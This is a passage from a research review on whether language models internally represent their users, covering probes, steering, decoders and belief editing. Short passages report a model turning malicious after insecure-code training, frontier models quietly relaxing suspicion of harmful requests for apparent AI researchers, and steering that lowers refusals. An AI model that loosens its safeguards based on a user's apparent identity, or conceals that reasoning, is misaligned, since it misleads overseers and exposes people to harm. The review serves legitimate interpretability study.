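*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, gives the fullest statement of the view that post-training draws on what pretraining supplied. It credits the idea to earlier authors, including Andreas. Its argument starts from a model's incentive to infer who wrote a text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Because these persist, inferring them makes that speaker's text easier to predict, so a base model learns to simulate a wide range of personas.

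In the formal statement of the persona selection model, pretraining yields a probability distribution over the characters that "the Assistant" might be, and each post-training example serves as evidence about which one it is. For a character $c$, a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, the update amounts to

$$P(c\mid x,y)\;\propto\;P(c)\,P(y\mid x,c)$$

Characters who would probably give that reply become more likely, and the others less likely. The same rule that made "colour" evidence of a British author is applied here to the writer of the reply.

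Marks and colleagues use this to explain a strange result. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, it began to say in unrelated conversations that it wanted to harm people. The same training did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Putting a vulnerability in someone's program is evidence of malice only if they didn't ask for it.

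The account is mainly about the Assistant and covers users only briefly, in the observation that predicting a forum discussion requires simulating the people in it. A natural extension is that a good reply to a six-year-old is evidence that the Assistant notices children. Post-training would then select a character who adapts to the reader, but the model would already have learned to recognise a six-year-old during pretraining.

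One of Marks and colleagues' own experiments shows that post-training, though not necessarily RLHF, also changes how a model predicts the user's words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue an unfinished message in which the user offers one task for heads and another for tails, and is about to report the coin flip. When heads meant a probability exercise and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water, the model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The bias towards the more acceptable task appeared across 50 variants. The base model gave each side about 50 per cent. The researchers suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model generates.

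### What later training could do with the same information

The main objection to this view is that post-training could still reorganise what a base model represents, or make those representations affect replies that they did not affect before. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes for emotion do equally well on base and post-trained models, although post-training changes the geometry of the representations.

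Successful steering doesn't rule out reorganisation either, because a vector can evidently keep working even as the representation it came from changes substantially. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the earliest usable trait vectors in OLMo-3 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their counterparts at the end of pretraining, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Those early vectors still steered the finished assistant.

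Marks and colleagues concede that some representations are new. They cite comparisons made with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. Most features carry over from the base model to the post-trained one, and in a comparison by Minder and colleagues, under 1 per cent were specific to the post-trained model. These new features often concern refusals, responses to false information, or the tokens of the chat template. The share is small, but it includes features for the template, which is what gives the model a "user". Features inherited from pretraining may also be easier for researchers to interpret, in which case less carries over than the published evidence suggests.

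*Language Models Model Us* treats users as ordinary authors but includes a guess that RLHF and other fine-tuning teach the model a special role for the current user. The difference would show when a young user pastes in a letter from their grandmother and asks for help with a reply. A model that infers only who wrote the current passage would represent an elderly woman. An assistant needs to keep track of the grandchild while reading the letter and in later turns, and to adapt its replies to them. A probe for the author's age could score equally well before and after post-training and miss that change.

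## The view that the measurements show wording, not a user model

The first two views disagree about when a model learns to represent its user, but both assume that the finished model does. Much of the evidence comes from linear probes, and sceptics doubt that the probes detect anything the model has inferred about the user. If a user writes "my grandchildren gave me this tablet", a classifier that only counts words can guess the user's age about as well as a probe on the model's activations.

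The dispute is mainly about Llama-2-Chat-13B, a post-trained model from Meta. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that it has an internal model of its user, from which they could read the person's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

### Probes trained on invented users

Training such a probe requires conversations labelled with facts about the user. Chen and colleagues found no suitable set of real ones, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generate 13,900 conversations, writing both the user's part and the assistant's. A typical instruction asked for a conversation with a male user and told the model to make sure the conversation reflected his gender. Some instructions for education suggested that the user might mention a diploma or degree. As a check, GPT-4 classified the invented users from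 the text. Its classifications matched the intended labels for 88 per cent of the age conversations, 93 per cent of the gender conversations and 95 per cent of the socioeconomic status conversations.

The researchers then added the start of an assistant message, "I think the [attribute] of this user is", to each conversation, filling in "age" or another attribute. They recorded the 5,120 activations at its last token in each layer and trained linear probes on them, which they called reading probes, for example to tell adolescents from everyone else. On conversations kept out of training, the best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the attribute.

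The added sentence prompts the network to infer the attribute, and ordinary chats don't include it. Chen and colleagues also trained control probes on the activations at the end of the user's last message, just before the reply begins. These were slightly less accurate, at 91 to 96 per cent.

The control probes were meant for steering. For each attribute, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They added the probe's weight vector to the activations in ten of the model's layers while the model wrote its reply. For gender, they did this once toward "female" and once toward "male", then asked GPT-4 which reply was more targeted to a woman, or to a man. GPT-4's choices matched the steering on all 30 questions for age and for education, on 29 for socioeconomic status and on 28 for gender, compared with about 15 expected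 from guessing. Vectors from the reading probes succeeded less often, at rates of 80 to 93 per cent.

### What a classifier can do with the words alone

Chen and colleagues' one argument that their probes detected more than wording was that accuracy generally rose in deeper layers. This is weak evidence, because accuracy would rise with depth even if the network only collected telltale words. The added sentence ends with the same word in every conversation, so the lowest layers at that word contain almost nothing about the user, while deeper layers bring in information from earlier words.

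Garg computed a wording baseline for all four attributes by training classifiers on short sequences of words and letters from the same invented conversations.

| Attribute | Wording baseline (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% (97–99) | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 92% (89–94) | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 97% (96–98) | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% (95–98) | 97% | 95% |

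Every reading probe scores within the baseline's margin of error, and every control probe scores below the baseline. A classifier given only the invented users' turns does about as well as the reading probes, so the clues are in what those users wrote.

To put such comparisons on a common scale, Garg defines a floor and a ceiling for any probe. Let $T$ be the property of interest, $I$ everything the model received, and $O$ a simpler description of it, here the counts of word and letter sequences. For a numerical property, the floor and the ceiling are the shares of its variance that $O$ and $I$ can predict:

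$$\rho_O^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)},\qquad \rho_I^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

The headroom is the gap between them, $\Delta=\rho_I^2-\rho_O^2$. If a probe on the activations $H$ predicts a share $R_H^2$ of the variance, it recovers this fraction of the headroom:

$$U_H=\frac{R_H^2-\rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2-\rho_O^2}$$

For categories such as gender, accuracy takes the place of the shares of variance. Garg could not estimate the ceiling for the user attributes and set it to 1, the highest possible value. The headroom for gender is then $1-0.92=0.08$, and the reading probe recovers

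$$U_H=\frac{0.94-0.92}{1-0.92}=0.25$$

of it. (Garg gives 0.27, from unrounded figures.) The result is fragile. With the floor at the bottom of its margin of error, 0.89, the fraction would be 0.45, and with the floor at the top, 0.94, it would be zero. Chen and colleagues tested gender on 480 conversations, so the probe's lead of two percentage points comes to about ten of them. Garg accordingly relies on the raw comparison and not on $U_H$ for these attributes.

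When Garg trained the word classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy was only 88 per cent for age, 76 per cent for gender and 90 per cent for socioeconomic status. Garg concludes that the classifier had partly learned GPT-3.5's style. That seems right for age and socioeconomic status, but less so for gender, because a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations reached only 77 per cent. Those conversations apparently contain fewer clues to gender. They could have provided a better measurement, because a probe would have had more room to outperform the word classifier, but the published scores pool both sources.

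A model's information about its user always comes from the text, so the question is whether someone could learn to extract it from a few thousand labelled examples, or whether that takes knowledge the model acquired earlier. Garg's method can detect such knowledge. In a test of a published claim that Llama-2 models represent where places are, the spelling of the names predicted 61 per cent of the variance in world coordinates. Probes on the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models reached 88 and 91 per cent, which is 70 and 77 per cent of the way from the spelling result to perfect prediction.

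Garg concludes only that the published accuracies cannot establish whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model, because the conversations were written to reveal the attribute. Where counting words gives 98 per cent accuracy, a network with a detailed estimate of the user's age will get the same score as one that only registers telltale words.

For the same reason, equal scores on these conversations before and after RLHF would not show that RLHF had left the user model unchanged.

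### Whether the steering results survive

The wording baseline does not explain the steering results. Chen and colleagues asked the same question about formal hairstyles when steering towards "female" and towards "male", so the difference between the replies must come from the change to the activations. Garg does not dispute this and notes that the headroom measure does not test whether a model uses the information. The control probes were less accurate than the word classifier on every attribute, but their vectors steered better than those of the more accurate reading probes. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the reading vectors push the activations outside the range that the model normally produces.

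It is less certain what the vectors represent. The invented adolescents differed from the other users in topic, tone and vocabulary, so a vector learned from them may contain any of these. When the researchers steered towards an adolescent, Llama-2-Chat opened with "Hey there!" and added emojis. A vector that encoded only a casual style could have the same effect, and GPT-4 might well count the response as a success.

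Steering also changed the content of the model's answers, not only their tone. When asked how to get from Los Angeles to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After it was steered towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights. The cars and New York apartments it recommended also became more expensive as the researchers strengthened the vector for high status. These changes fit a representation of how much money the user has, but they would equally fit a representation of the conversation as one about saving or spending money, without reference to any particular person.

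It is also unclear how much replies depend on these directions when nobody adds a vector. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared two clues to gender that could occur in ordinary prompts, a wording style associated with men or women and the name the writer signs with. Probes identified the wording style with 98.8 per cent accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7 per cent. Only the wording style affected the replies. This somewhat supports the sceptical view, because a model that adapted to its user's gender should react to a signature. But the name was much harder to read from the activations, so the model may have treated it as weak evidence of gender.

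The steering results are therefore still evidence that Llama-2-Chat's activations contain something that changes its replies to suit different kinds of user. They don't establish that this something represents the user's age or wealth, rather than the style and subject matter that go with them.

### Conversations with real people

Real users do not write in order to reveal their age, so their conversations are a harder test. Chen and colleagues came closer to this test by using comments from 3,044 Reddit users of known gender. They put five comments from each person into a user message and applied the probes trained on invented conversations. Balanced accuracy, which gives men and women equal weight, was 85 per cent for the reading probe and 70 per cent for the control probe.

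The 85 per cent figure may be the paper's best evidence that a probe can find more than role-played clues, but it has no wording baseline. Someone could still provide one by training a word classifier on the invented conversations and testing it on the same comments. If the classifier did little better than chance, the reading probe's result would be impressive.

Other research gives a reason to distrust probes trained on artificial clues. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that probes trained on prompts with explicit statements about the user were almost perfect on similar prompts but failed to transfer to the beliefs a model had formed from natural conversation.

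Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used two collections of real conversations whose participants had reported their own demographics. PRISM has 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 in English by 1,220 people in India and the United States. The researchers tested only post-trained models, with no base models for comparison.

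First they gave PRISM conversations to Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, and asked it to choose the user's group in each of seven categories. The majority baseline always predicts the most common group. The scores are micro-averaged F1, which here amounts to the percentage of correct answers.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
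| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |

Kimi beat the baseline only for gender and English proficiency. It named common groups too often and never placed a user in the group aged 55 or over.

A model's answers may understate what its activations contain. When asked outright, Llama-2-Chat declined to guess the user's gender in 88 per cent of Chen and colleagues' conversations, although the reading probe was right 94 per cent of the time. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore also trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 3 12B IT. In some of the later layers, these probes beat both random guessing and the majority baseline for every attribute except education in PRISM. Their scores were still poor, peaking at about 40 out of 100 on a measure that counts small groups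 as much as large ones. The best scores rose to around 70 when the researchers reduced each attribute to two equally large groups, often far apart, such as users aged 18 to 24 and users over 55.

The probes did best on English proficiency, the attribute a person's wording shows most directly. Neplenbroek and colleagues did not compare the probes with a word classifier, so even their modest lead over the majority baseline may come from wording.

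### What the topic of a conversation explains

The same study measured how earlier conversation affects advice. After each conversation, the researchers added 50 questions on each of five topics (salaries, government benefits, medical care, law and politics) and recorded the answers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen3.6 27B. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Recommendations differed by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

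Topic predicted much more of this variation than demographics did. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about tight budgets or looking for a job. For Gemma, the researchers compared pairs of PRISM users by topic and group:

| Average difference in recommended salary | Same group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
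| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

A change of topic adds 173 to 194 dollars to the difference, and a change of group adds 4 to 25.

Topics also correlate with demographics. Younger people ask about job searches more often, which helps to explain why they receive slightly lower salary recommendations, even if the language model does not estimate their age. Including topic in the statistical model reduced the influence of the demographic features by about 15 per cent, so topic accounts for only part of the link between demographics and advice.

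Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that implicit demographic inference is unlikely to be the main cause of the differences in advice. Their evidence is convincing for the attributes they measured, but much weaker against user models in general. If a language model represents a 60-year-old as a student and answers accordingly, it has a user model, but a probe trained on the user's real age would miss it. They also did not measure income. Someone planning a luxury holiday probably has money, and a language model that infers this and recommends a higher salary is using a user model. A regression cannot distinguish that from a direct link between mentions of luxury and larger numbers in the answer.

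Some of the topic effects are hard to explain as inferences about the user. The models were more likely to advise seeing a doctor after conversations about pets. After conversations about abortion, Gemma gave more favourable legal advice, while Qwen gave less favourable advice. These results suggest that much of what looks like tailoring is a side effect of the preceding text.

### Evidence that would answer the objection

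A better test needs text whose wording alone does not reveal the user's age. For example, one user might mention being in the last year of school when the Berlin Wall went up, and another might mention being in the last year of school when it came down. In 2026, the first would be in their early eighties and the second in their mid-fifties. If the Wall never appears in the training conversations, a word classifier cannot connect either sentence with an age, but a model that has learned the dates 1961 and 1989 can. Giving the older user a teenager's slang would make the test harder, because the wording would then suggest the wrong age.

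Researchers have run tests of this kind for properties other than the user's. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether activations contain information about the capabilities a question demands, using a set that included 220 questions with misleading surface clues. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified 79 per cent of these correctly on the aspect the clues were meant to disguise. Three classifiers that used only the text, including one based on sentence embeddings from another neural network, were correct on about 62 per cent. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a probe and a word classifier on synthetic conversations and tested them on other datasets, where the word classifier did significantly worse than the probe. Neither result concerns user models, but both show that a probe can beat a wording baseline when wording alone is not enough to do well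 on the test.

The test also needs an intervention to check that the model uses the information. A researcher could ask the same question about pension savings on behalf of both Berlin Wall users, then shift the activations along the age vector. For comparison, the researcher would steer with a style vector, taken from formal and casual messages by people of the same age. If the age vector changed the savings advice and the style vector changed only its tone, style would no longer be a plausible explanation. Removing the age information should then make the advice to the two users more alike, which would show that the model had relied on that information before the intervention.

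## Beliefs about the user that shape the answer

A model that represents a 60-year-old user as a student will answer as it would answer a student, so a researcher who wants to predict its replies has to find out how it represents the user, whether or not that representation is accurate. Chen and colleagues instead scored their probes against the attributes assigned to the invented users.

Which of two probes scores higher can depend on whether they are tested against the user's real gender or the model's guess. Suppose a model guesses the gender of 70 per cent of its users correctly and adapts its replies to the guess. A probe that read every guess perfectly would match the users' real gender only 70 per cent of the time. Another probe might reach 80 per cent by picking up clues that have no effect on the replies. This second probe would be less useful for predicting what the model will do,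 even though it detects gender more accurately.

### Finding a belief in behaviour

It is useful to call such an assumption a belief if it predicts many different replies. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on questions that had nothing to do with the user. In one of their three domains, models received data on 500 patients and answered 16 questions about each. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient for chronic kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder supposed that a single hidden number $z$, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the answers about one patient. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they assumed

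$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z)$$

where the logit turns a probability into log-odds. The numbers $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the same for every patient, so only $z$ can account for differences between patients. They estimated $z$ from the answers to some questions and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions typically ranked 80 to 95 per cent of cases correctly, while weaker models were much less predictable.

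The same reasoning applies to users. If a model's assumption that someone lives in Japan predicts its advice on driving licences, currency and holidays, it makes sense to call that assumption a belief about the user, without claiming that the model is conscious.

To find such beliefs, Choi and colleagues take a conversation $x$ and add indirect follow-up questions whose answers depend on the attribute being tested. For example, they might ask where to renew a driving licence to find out which country the model assumes. If the model names a renewal centre in Tokyo, it assumes the user lives in Japan. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads each reply and assigns a probability to every possible value of the attribute and to "none of the above". The average of these probabilities over the replies is the tested model's revealed belief, $A_{\text{revealed}}(x)$.

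Asking the model outright would be simpler, and Smolin and Wilder found that the probabilities a capable model states are fairly good measures of its beliefs. Beliefs about users are harder to measure this way because a model may decline to guess someone's gender, or may act on an assumption without mentioning it. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) report in *User awareness in frontier models* that recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when the user appears to be a well-known AI researcher. According to *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, which cites this work, the models rarely mention this awareness.

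Indirect questions can also mislead, because their wording can determine the answer. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to write a story about the user in the third person, the main character was almost always female. For real conversations, they found only two requests that worked, which asked for an obituary of the user and a Wikipedia infobox (the box of basic facts beside a biography). Both worked only for gender and only on the 8-billion-parameter model.

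With revealed belief defined, Choi and colleagues' two tests for a user model take a precise form. Let $h(x)$ be the activations and $\hat A$ a decoder that extracts the attribute from them. Consistency requires the decoder to agree with the revealed belief:

$$\hat A(h(x)) = A_{\text{revealed}}(x)$$

Control requires more. The researchers edit the activations from $h$ to $h'$ so that the decoder reports a new value $a'$, and then check whether the model's behaviour reveals the new value too:

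$$A_{\text{revealed}}(x;\,h\to h') = a'$$

If the decoder's answer changes from "female" to "male", for example, the model's suggestions for a formal outfit should change as well.

### How Transluce trained its decoder

For training, Choi and colleagues created a synthetic dataset called SynthSys. It covers 80 attributes, each with 3 to 20 possible values. Every example pairs a system prompt that reveals the attribute with a question whose answer depends on it. In one example, the system prompt describes someone "who fits in exercise a few times each month", and the user asks how many calories to eat per day.

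The researchers kept an example only if the model's reply revealed the intended value and made that value more probable than it was without the system prompt. The comparison matters because models have strong defaults, such as assuming that the user lives in the United States. The researchers kept 78,964 of 399,232 candidate examples (20%) for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 109,514 of 421,632 (26%) for the 70-billion-parameter version. Because the decoder learned only from cases in which the model visibly used the attribute, its accuracy on such cases does not show how often models adapt to their users in general.

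The decoder is a second copy of the same Llama model with a small set of added weights. It receives the first model's activations in place of ordinary text, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", and learns to give the answer that matches the revealed belief. This method, LatentQA, comes from earlier work by Pan and colleagues. Because the decoder can take any question, it can also answer questions about attributes it was not trained on. Choi and colleagues held back six of the 80 attributes to test this.

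The decoder received activations only from the user's question, not from the system prompt. The question about calories contains no clue to how often the user exercises, so a correct answer from the decoder shows that the model had carried this information forward from the system prompt to the place where it was about to use it. It does not show that the model can infer such things from subtle evidence, because the system prompt nearly stated them.

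### The test on real conversations

The evidence from PRISM, a collection of real conversations that Neplenbroek and colleagues also used, is subtler. In conversations where the infobox and the obituary revealed the same gender, the decoder for the 8-billion-parameter model matched the user's stated gender 61 per cent of the time, and the model's answer when asked directly matched it 56 per cent of the time. The decoder matched the gender revealed by the infobox and obituary more often, 73 per cent of the time.

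The gap between 61 and 73 per cent is expected if the decoder detects the model's assumptions, including the mistaken ones. Whether 73 per cent is a good result depends on how evenly those assumptions were split. If the model assumed that 70 per cent of the users were men, a decoder that always predicted "male" would score 70 per cent.

A linear probe trained on the users' real gender predicted the revealed belief less well than the decoder did, even though the probe had the advantage of training on PRISM conversations. This supports the claim that predicting what the model believes about a user is different from predicting what is true of the user. However, the probe received activations from only one layer at the five tokens that open the assistant's turn, while the decoder received them from the user's entire last message.

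For the larger model, the decoder matched users' stated gender 47 per cent of the time, no better than always naming the more common gender in Neplenbroek and colleagues' sample. Asking the model directly was far less accurate, at 26 per cent for open questions and 6 per cent for multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking directly may become less reliable as models become more capable.

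None of these scores rules out the possibility that a decoder may be detecting only the user's wording. Garg raised this objection to simple probes, and it applies more strongly to a decoder that is itself a language model, because that decoder could reconstruct roughly what the user wrote and then make its own guess about the user.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues show in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) that this worry is realistic. They trained a LatentQA decoder on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the smaller of Transluce's two models, and had it answer factual questions from activations, such as which currency a country uses. Its average accuracy over six kinds of question was 64 per cent. The same Llama model also scored 64 per cent when given only the text. In another experiment, they trained a network to rebuild the text from the activations, and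 answers based on the rebuilt text were about as accurate as the decoder's for most kinds of question. When the decoder had learned facts that the model producing the activations had not, its answers often drew on those facts.

These questions were about the world, so the result does not transfer directly to questions about users. Choi and colleagues make nearly the same comparison for users when they give the conversation to the same Llama model and ask it about the user. The decoder scored five points higher, but this is weak evidence that it extracts more than the text provides, because a chat model that tends not to guess gender will do badly when asked, even if it could infer the answer. A fairer baseline, which Choi and colleagues do not report, would be a copy of Llama trained on the same questions and answers as the decoder but given the text instead of the activations.

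### Editing the belief

The control test is stronger evidence. To change a user's assumed country from Switzerland to Lebanon, Choi and colleagues wrote ten questions and answers consistent with Lebanon. They then adjusted the activations in 20 small steps, each making the decoder more likely to give those answers. They put the adjusted activations back into the first model and had it write an infobox about the user.

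The result depended on which layers the decoder could access. One version read a single middle layer and another read all of them. Both read beliefs about equally well, but only edits made through the all-layer version reliably changed what the model wrote. With the single-layer version, the decoder's answer moved to the new value while the model's behaviour changed much less. The edits had evidently found something to which the decoder responded and the model largely did not. (The all-layer edits also overwrite far more of the computation, which may be part of the reason they work better.)

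A decoder trained on Pan and colleagues' more general data read user attributes from SynthSys slightly less accurately than Transluce's own decoder. It was almost perfect at reading them from a set of short self-descriptions, but it was worse than Transluce's decoder at controlling the model's replies on that same set. This is further evidence that accuracy at reading an attribute is a poor guide to whether a decoder has found what drives the reply.

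Writing an infobox is also a narrow behaviour. For gender, the researchers measured the probability of each word after "gender =", which is closer to asking the model about gender directly than to observing the advice it gives.

Choi and colleagues then edited the model without using the decoder. They traced which neurons influenced the country in the infobox and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. One prompt came from an invented user who can't start the day without kimchi jjigae, a Korean stew. When the researchers amplified the France neurons while a model processed a user's message, the model became more likely to give France as the country in the infobox, and the decoder's answers shifted correspondingly. The decoder had not been trained on such edits. This time the single-layer version did as well as the other version.

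This experiment is Transluce's best evidence against the wording objection. The user's words stayed the same, so a classifier given only those words would have returned the same country throughout. The neurons may represent the user's country, or they may only make "France" a more likely word. Generating an infobox about the user's neighbour would help to distinguish these explanations. If the same edit also changed the neighbour's country to France, the neurons would not be specific to the user.

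### Removing the effect of a cue

Researchers can also start from a change in the model's behaviour and look for its internal cause. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) had GPT-4o write pairs of conversations on the same topics. In one conversation of each pair, the user's turns contained cues associated with a group, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or the slang "no cap", and the other had neutral phrases in their place. Both ended with a request for five films. The researchers gave the conversations to five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

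For each pair they measured how far the cue moved the activations at the end of the request:

$$s=\frac{\lVert \mathbf{A}(C_{\text{cue}},x)-\mathbf{A}(C_{\text{neutral}},x)\rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{A}(x)\rVert}$$

Here $C_{\text{cue}}$ and $C_{\text{neutral}}$ are the two conversations and $x$ is the request for films. Dividing by the size of the activations for the request alone makes layers comparable. The researchers averaged $s$ over the layers that carried the cue's effect on the output.

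Cues associated with Black users changed the recommendations in all five models. Across the 50 pairs, the size of the change correlated at 0.72 to 0.85 with the increase in films that GPT-4o linked to Black users. Cues associated with White users produced no significant change in any model, and the corresponding correlations were at most 0.34.

In the three smaller models, Yan and colleagues also removed the direction of the movement from the activations while the model wrote its reply. This could suppress the change in recommendations, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased the stereotyping. But when a conversation contained cues to two attributes, they could remove one effect without disturbing the other only for some models and attributes.

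The models evidently used whatever this direction encodes, but that may be the subject of the conversation rather than a belief about the user, because the cues changed the subject too. A teacher planning a lesson on Kwanzaa might get many of the same films. If removing the direction had the same effect on the teacher's recommendations, the direction would encode the subject and not the person asking.

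### A belief compressed into 128 numbers

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, researchers in Munich trained one representation for both reading and editing a model's beliefs about its user. They applied the method to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B and to 13 user attributes. Five are demographic, such as gender and income, and the other eight include the user's intent, emotional state and trust in AI.

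The researchers ask a model multiple-choice questions about the user in a conversation $c$. They vary the wording and the order of the options, then average the probabilities the model gives to each value of an attribute $a$. They treat the resulting distribution $\mathbf{b}_a(c)$ as the model's belief about that attribute.

They then use two copies of the model. The teacher receives the conversation, and the student receives only a question about the user. A matrix $\mathbf{A}$ compresses the teacher's activations at the last token of the conversation into a vector of 128 numbers, and a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ adds that vector to the student's activations:

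$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{user}}=\mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{teacher}},\qquad \mathbf{h}_{\text{student}}\leftarrow\mathbf{h}_{\text{student}}+\mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{user}}$$

Training leaves both copies of the model unchanged and adjusts only the two matrices, so as to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{c,a}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbf{b}_a(c)\,\|\,\hat{\mathbf{b}}_a(c)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{b}}_a(c)$ is the student's distribution over the answers. The loss is zero if a student that never received the conversation answers exactly as the model does with the conversation in front of it. Everything the student has to go on must pass through the 128 numbers. About 58,000 conversations went into training and testing, of which some 27,000 were real chats and the rest adversarial prompts.

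The researchers edited a belief by subtracting the average vector for one value, such as "male", from the average for another, such as "female", and adding the difference through $\mathbf{B}$. They compared this with the same procedure on the raw activations and with random vectors, counting how often the model's answer about the user changed to the target value.

| Model | 128-number user vector | Raw activations | Random vector |
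|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The direction in which $\mathbf{B}$ writes the vector matters too. When the researchers kept the vector and replaced $\mathbf{B}$ with a random matrix of the same kind, Llama's answers flipped less often for 85 of the 86 pairs of values.

In Llama, however, an edit aimed at one attribute also changed the answers about the other 12 attributes 37 per cent of the time, which is more often than steering the raw activations changed the answer it was aimed at. Some spillover would be reasonable, since a user who becomes hostile should also seem less trusting. But with this much spillover, it is risky to attribute a change in behaviour to the one attribute that the researchers meant to edit.

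The student does not see the conversation, but this only partly answers the wording objection. The 128-number vector is too small to hold the full text, but it can easily record that a message was informal and concerned job searches. The student could then guess the user's age from that summary. Training would reward this as much as passing on a guess the teacher had already made. The researchers did not test how well a classifier could predict the model's beliefs from the words alone.

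These beliefs also differ from the revealed beliefs that Choi and colleagues measured, which are the model's answers to direct questions. The flip rates count changes in those answers. For other behaviour, the researchers mostly give examples, such as a story whose protagonist changes gender or travel advice that suggests cheaper options when the user's assumed income falls.

### Stated cues and natural conversation

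The Munich researchers also trained probes on prompts in which the user states the attribute outright, as in "Hi! I don't have much money", before giving an unrelated task. On new prompts like these, the probes for Llama scored 0.99 on macro-F1, which counts rare and common values equally. On natural conversations, where they were graded against the model's own belief, they scored 0.43, while chance was about 0.34. The other two models showed the same drop. Probes trained on Llama's activations from natural conversations scored higher on natural conversations, at 0.70, but lower on the stated cues, at 0.72.

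This is a serious problem for probes trained on explicit cues, since near-perfect accuracy on such prompts was almost no guide to accuracy elsewhere. It doesn't prove that models represent a stated attribute differently from an inferred one, because the two test sets also differ in length and subject, and many of the "natural" conversations were adversarial prompts. The same doubt applies to SynthSys, which relies on cues in system prompts, although Transluce's decoder still matched the revealed gender in 73 per cent of cases when applied to PRISM.

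### Inferred intent and refusal

The Munich researchers measured refusal more carefully than any other behaviour. Their vectors for four attributes of the user (benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a conversational manner) pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. Llama's position along that direction predicted whether it would refuse a prompt, with an AUC of 0.94 on 390 prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

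They then shifted the inferred intent towards benign without changing the harmful requests. Llama refused noticeably fewer of them but still refused most. Random vectors of the same size and a gender vector had weaker effects. The researchers conclude that refusal depends partly on what the model infers about the user.

This supports part of Hryszko's prediction that a representation of hostile and honest users would track whether a model complies. But the adversarial conversations used in training mostly contained harmful requests, so a vector that distinguishes them from ordinary chats may also encode how harmful the request is. Adding the "benign" vector could then make the request seem harmless without changing the model's representation of the user. The gender control does not rule this out, because gender has little connection with harmfulness. A better control would have a credible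 safety inspector and someone planning an attack ask the same dangerous-sounding question in separate conversations, and test whether the vector distinguishes the two people.

### Similar users in different models

In each of the three models, the user vectors lie close together, with an average cosine similarity to their centre of about 0.9. The researchers interpret the centre as a default user, who in all three is male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign. Of these traits, only "benign" came out with high confidence, and the researchers think the default probably reflects the conversations they used.

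The researchers used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the differences between users. CKA measures whether conversations that have similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in another. Identical patterns score 1. The three pairs of models scored between 0.73 and 0.79, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled the conversations.

They also took conversations about which two models held different beliefs, and rotated the first model's vectors to fit the second's. A probe for the second model then detected the first model's belief in 53 to 54 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent after a random rotation. The two models' representations therefore match well enough for some specific beliefs to transfer, at least as measured by a probe.

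The shuffled comparison is a weak test, because two sets of word counts from the same conversations would also align with each other and lose that alignment after shuffling. Comparing the user vectors with text embeddings from an unrelated network would show how much of the similarity comes from the conversations themselves. Any remaining similarity would suggest that the models learned to represent users from something they share. This could be the web text used in pretraining or the broadly similar post-training that Llama, Qwen and OLMo went through.

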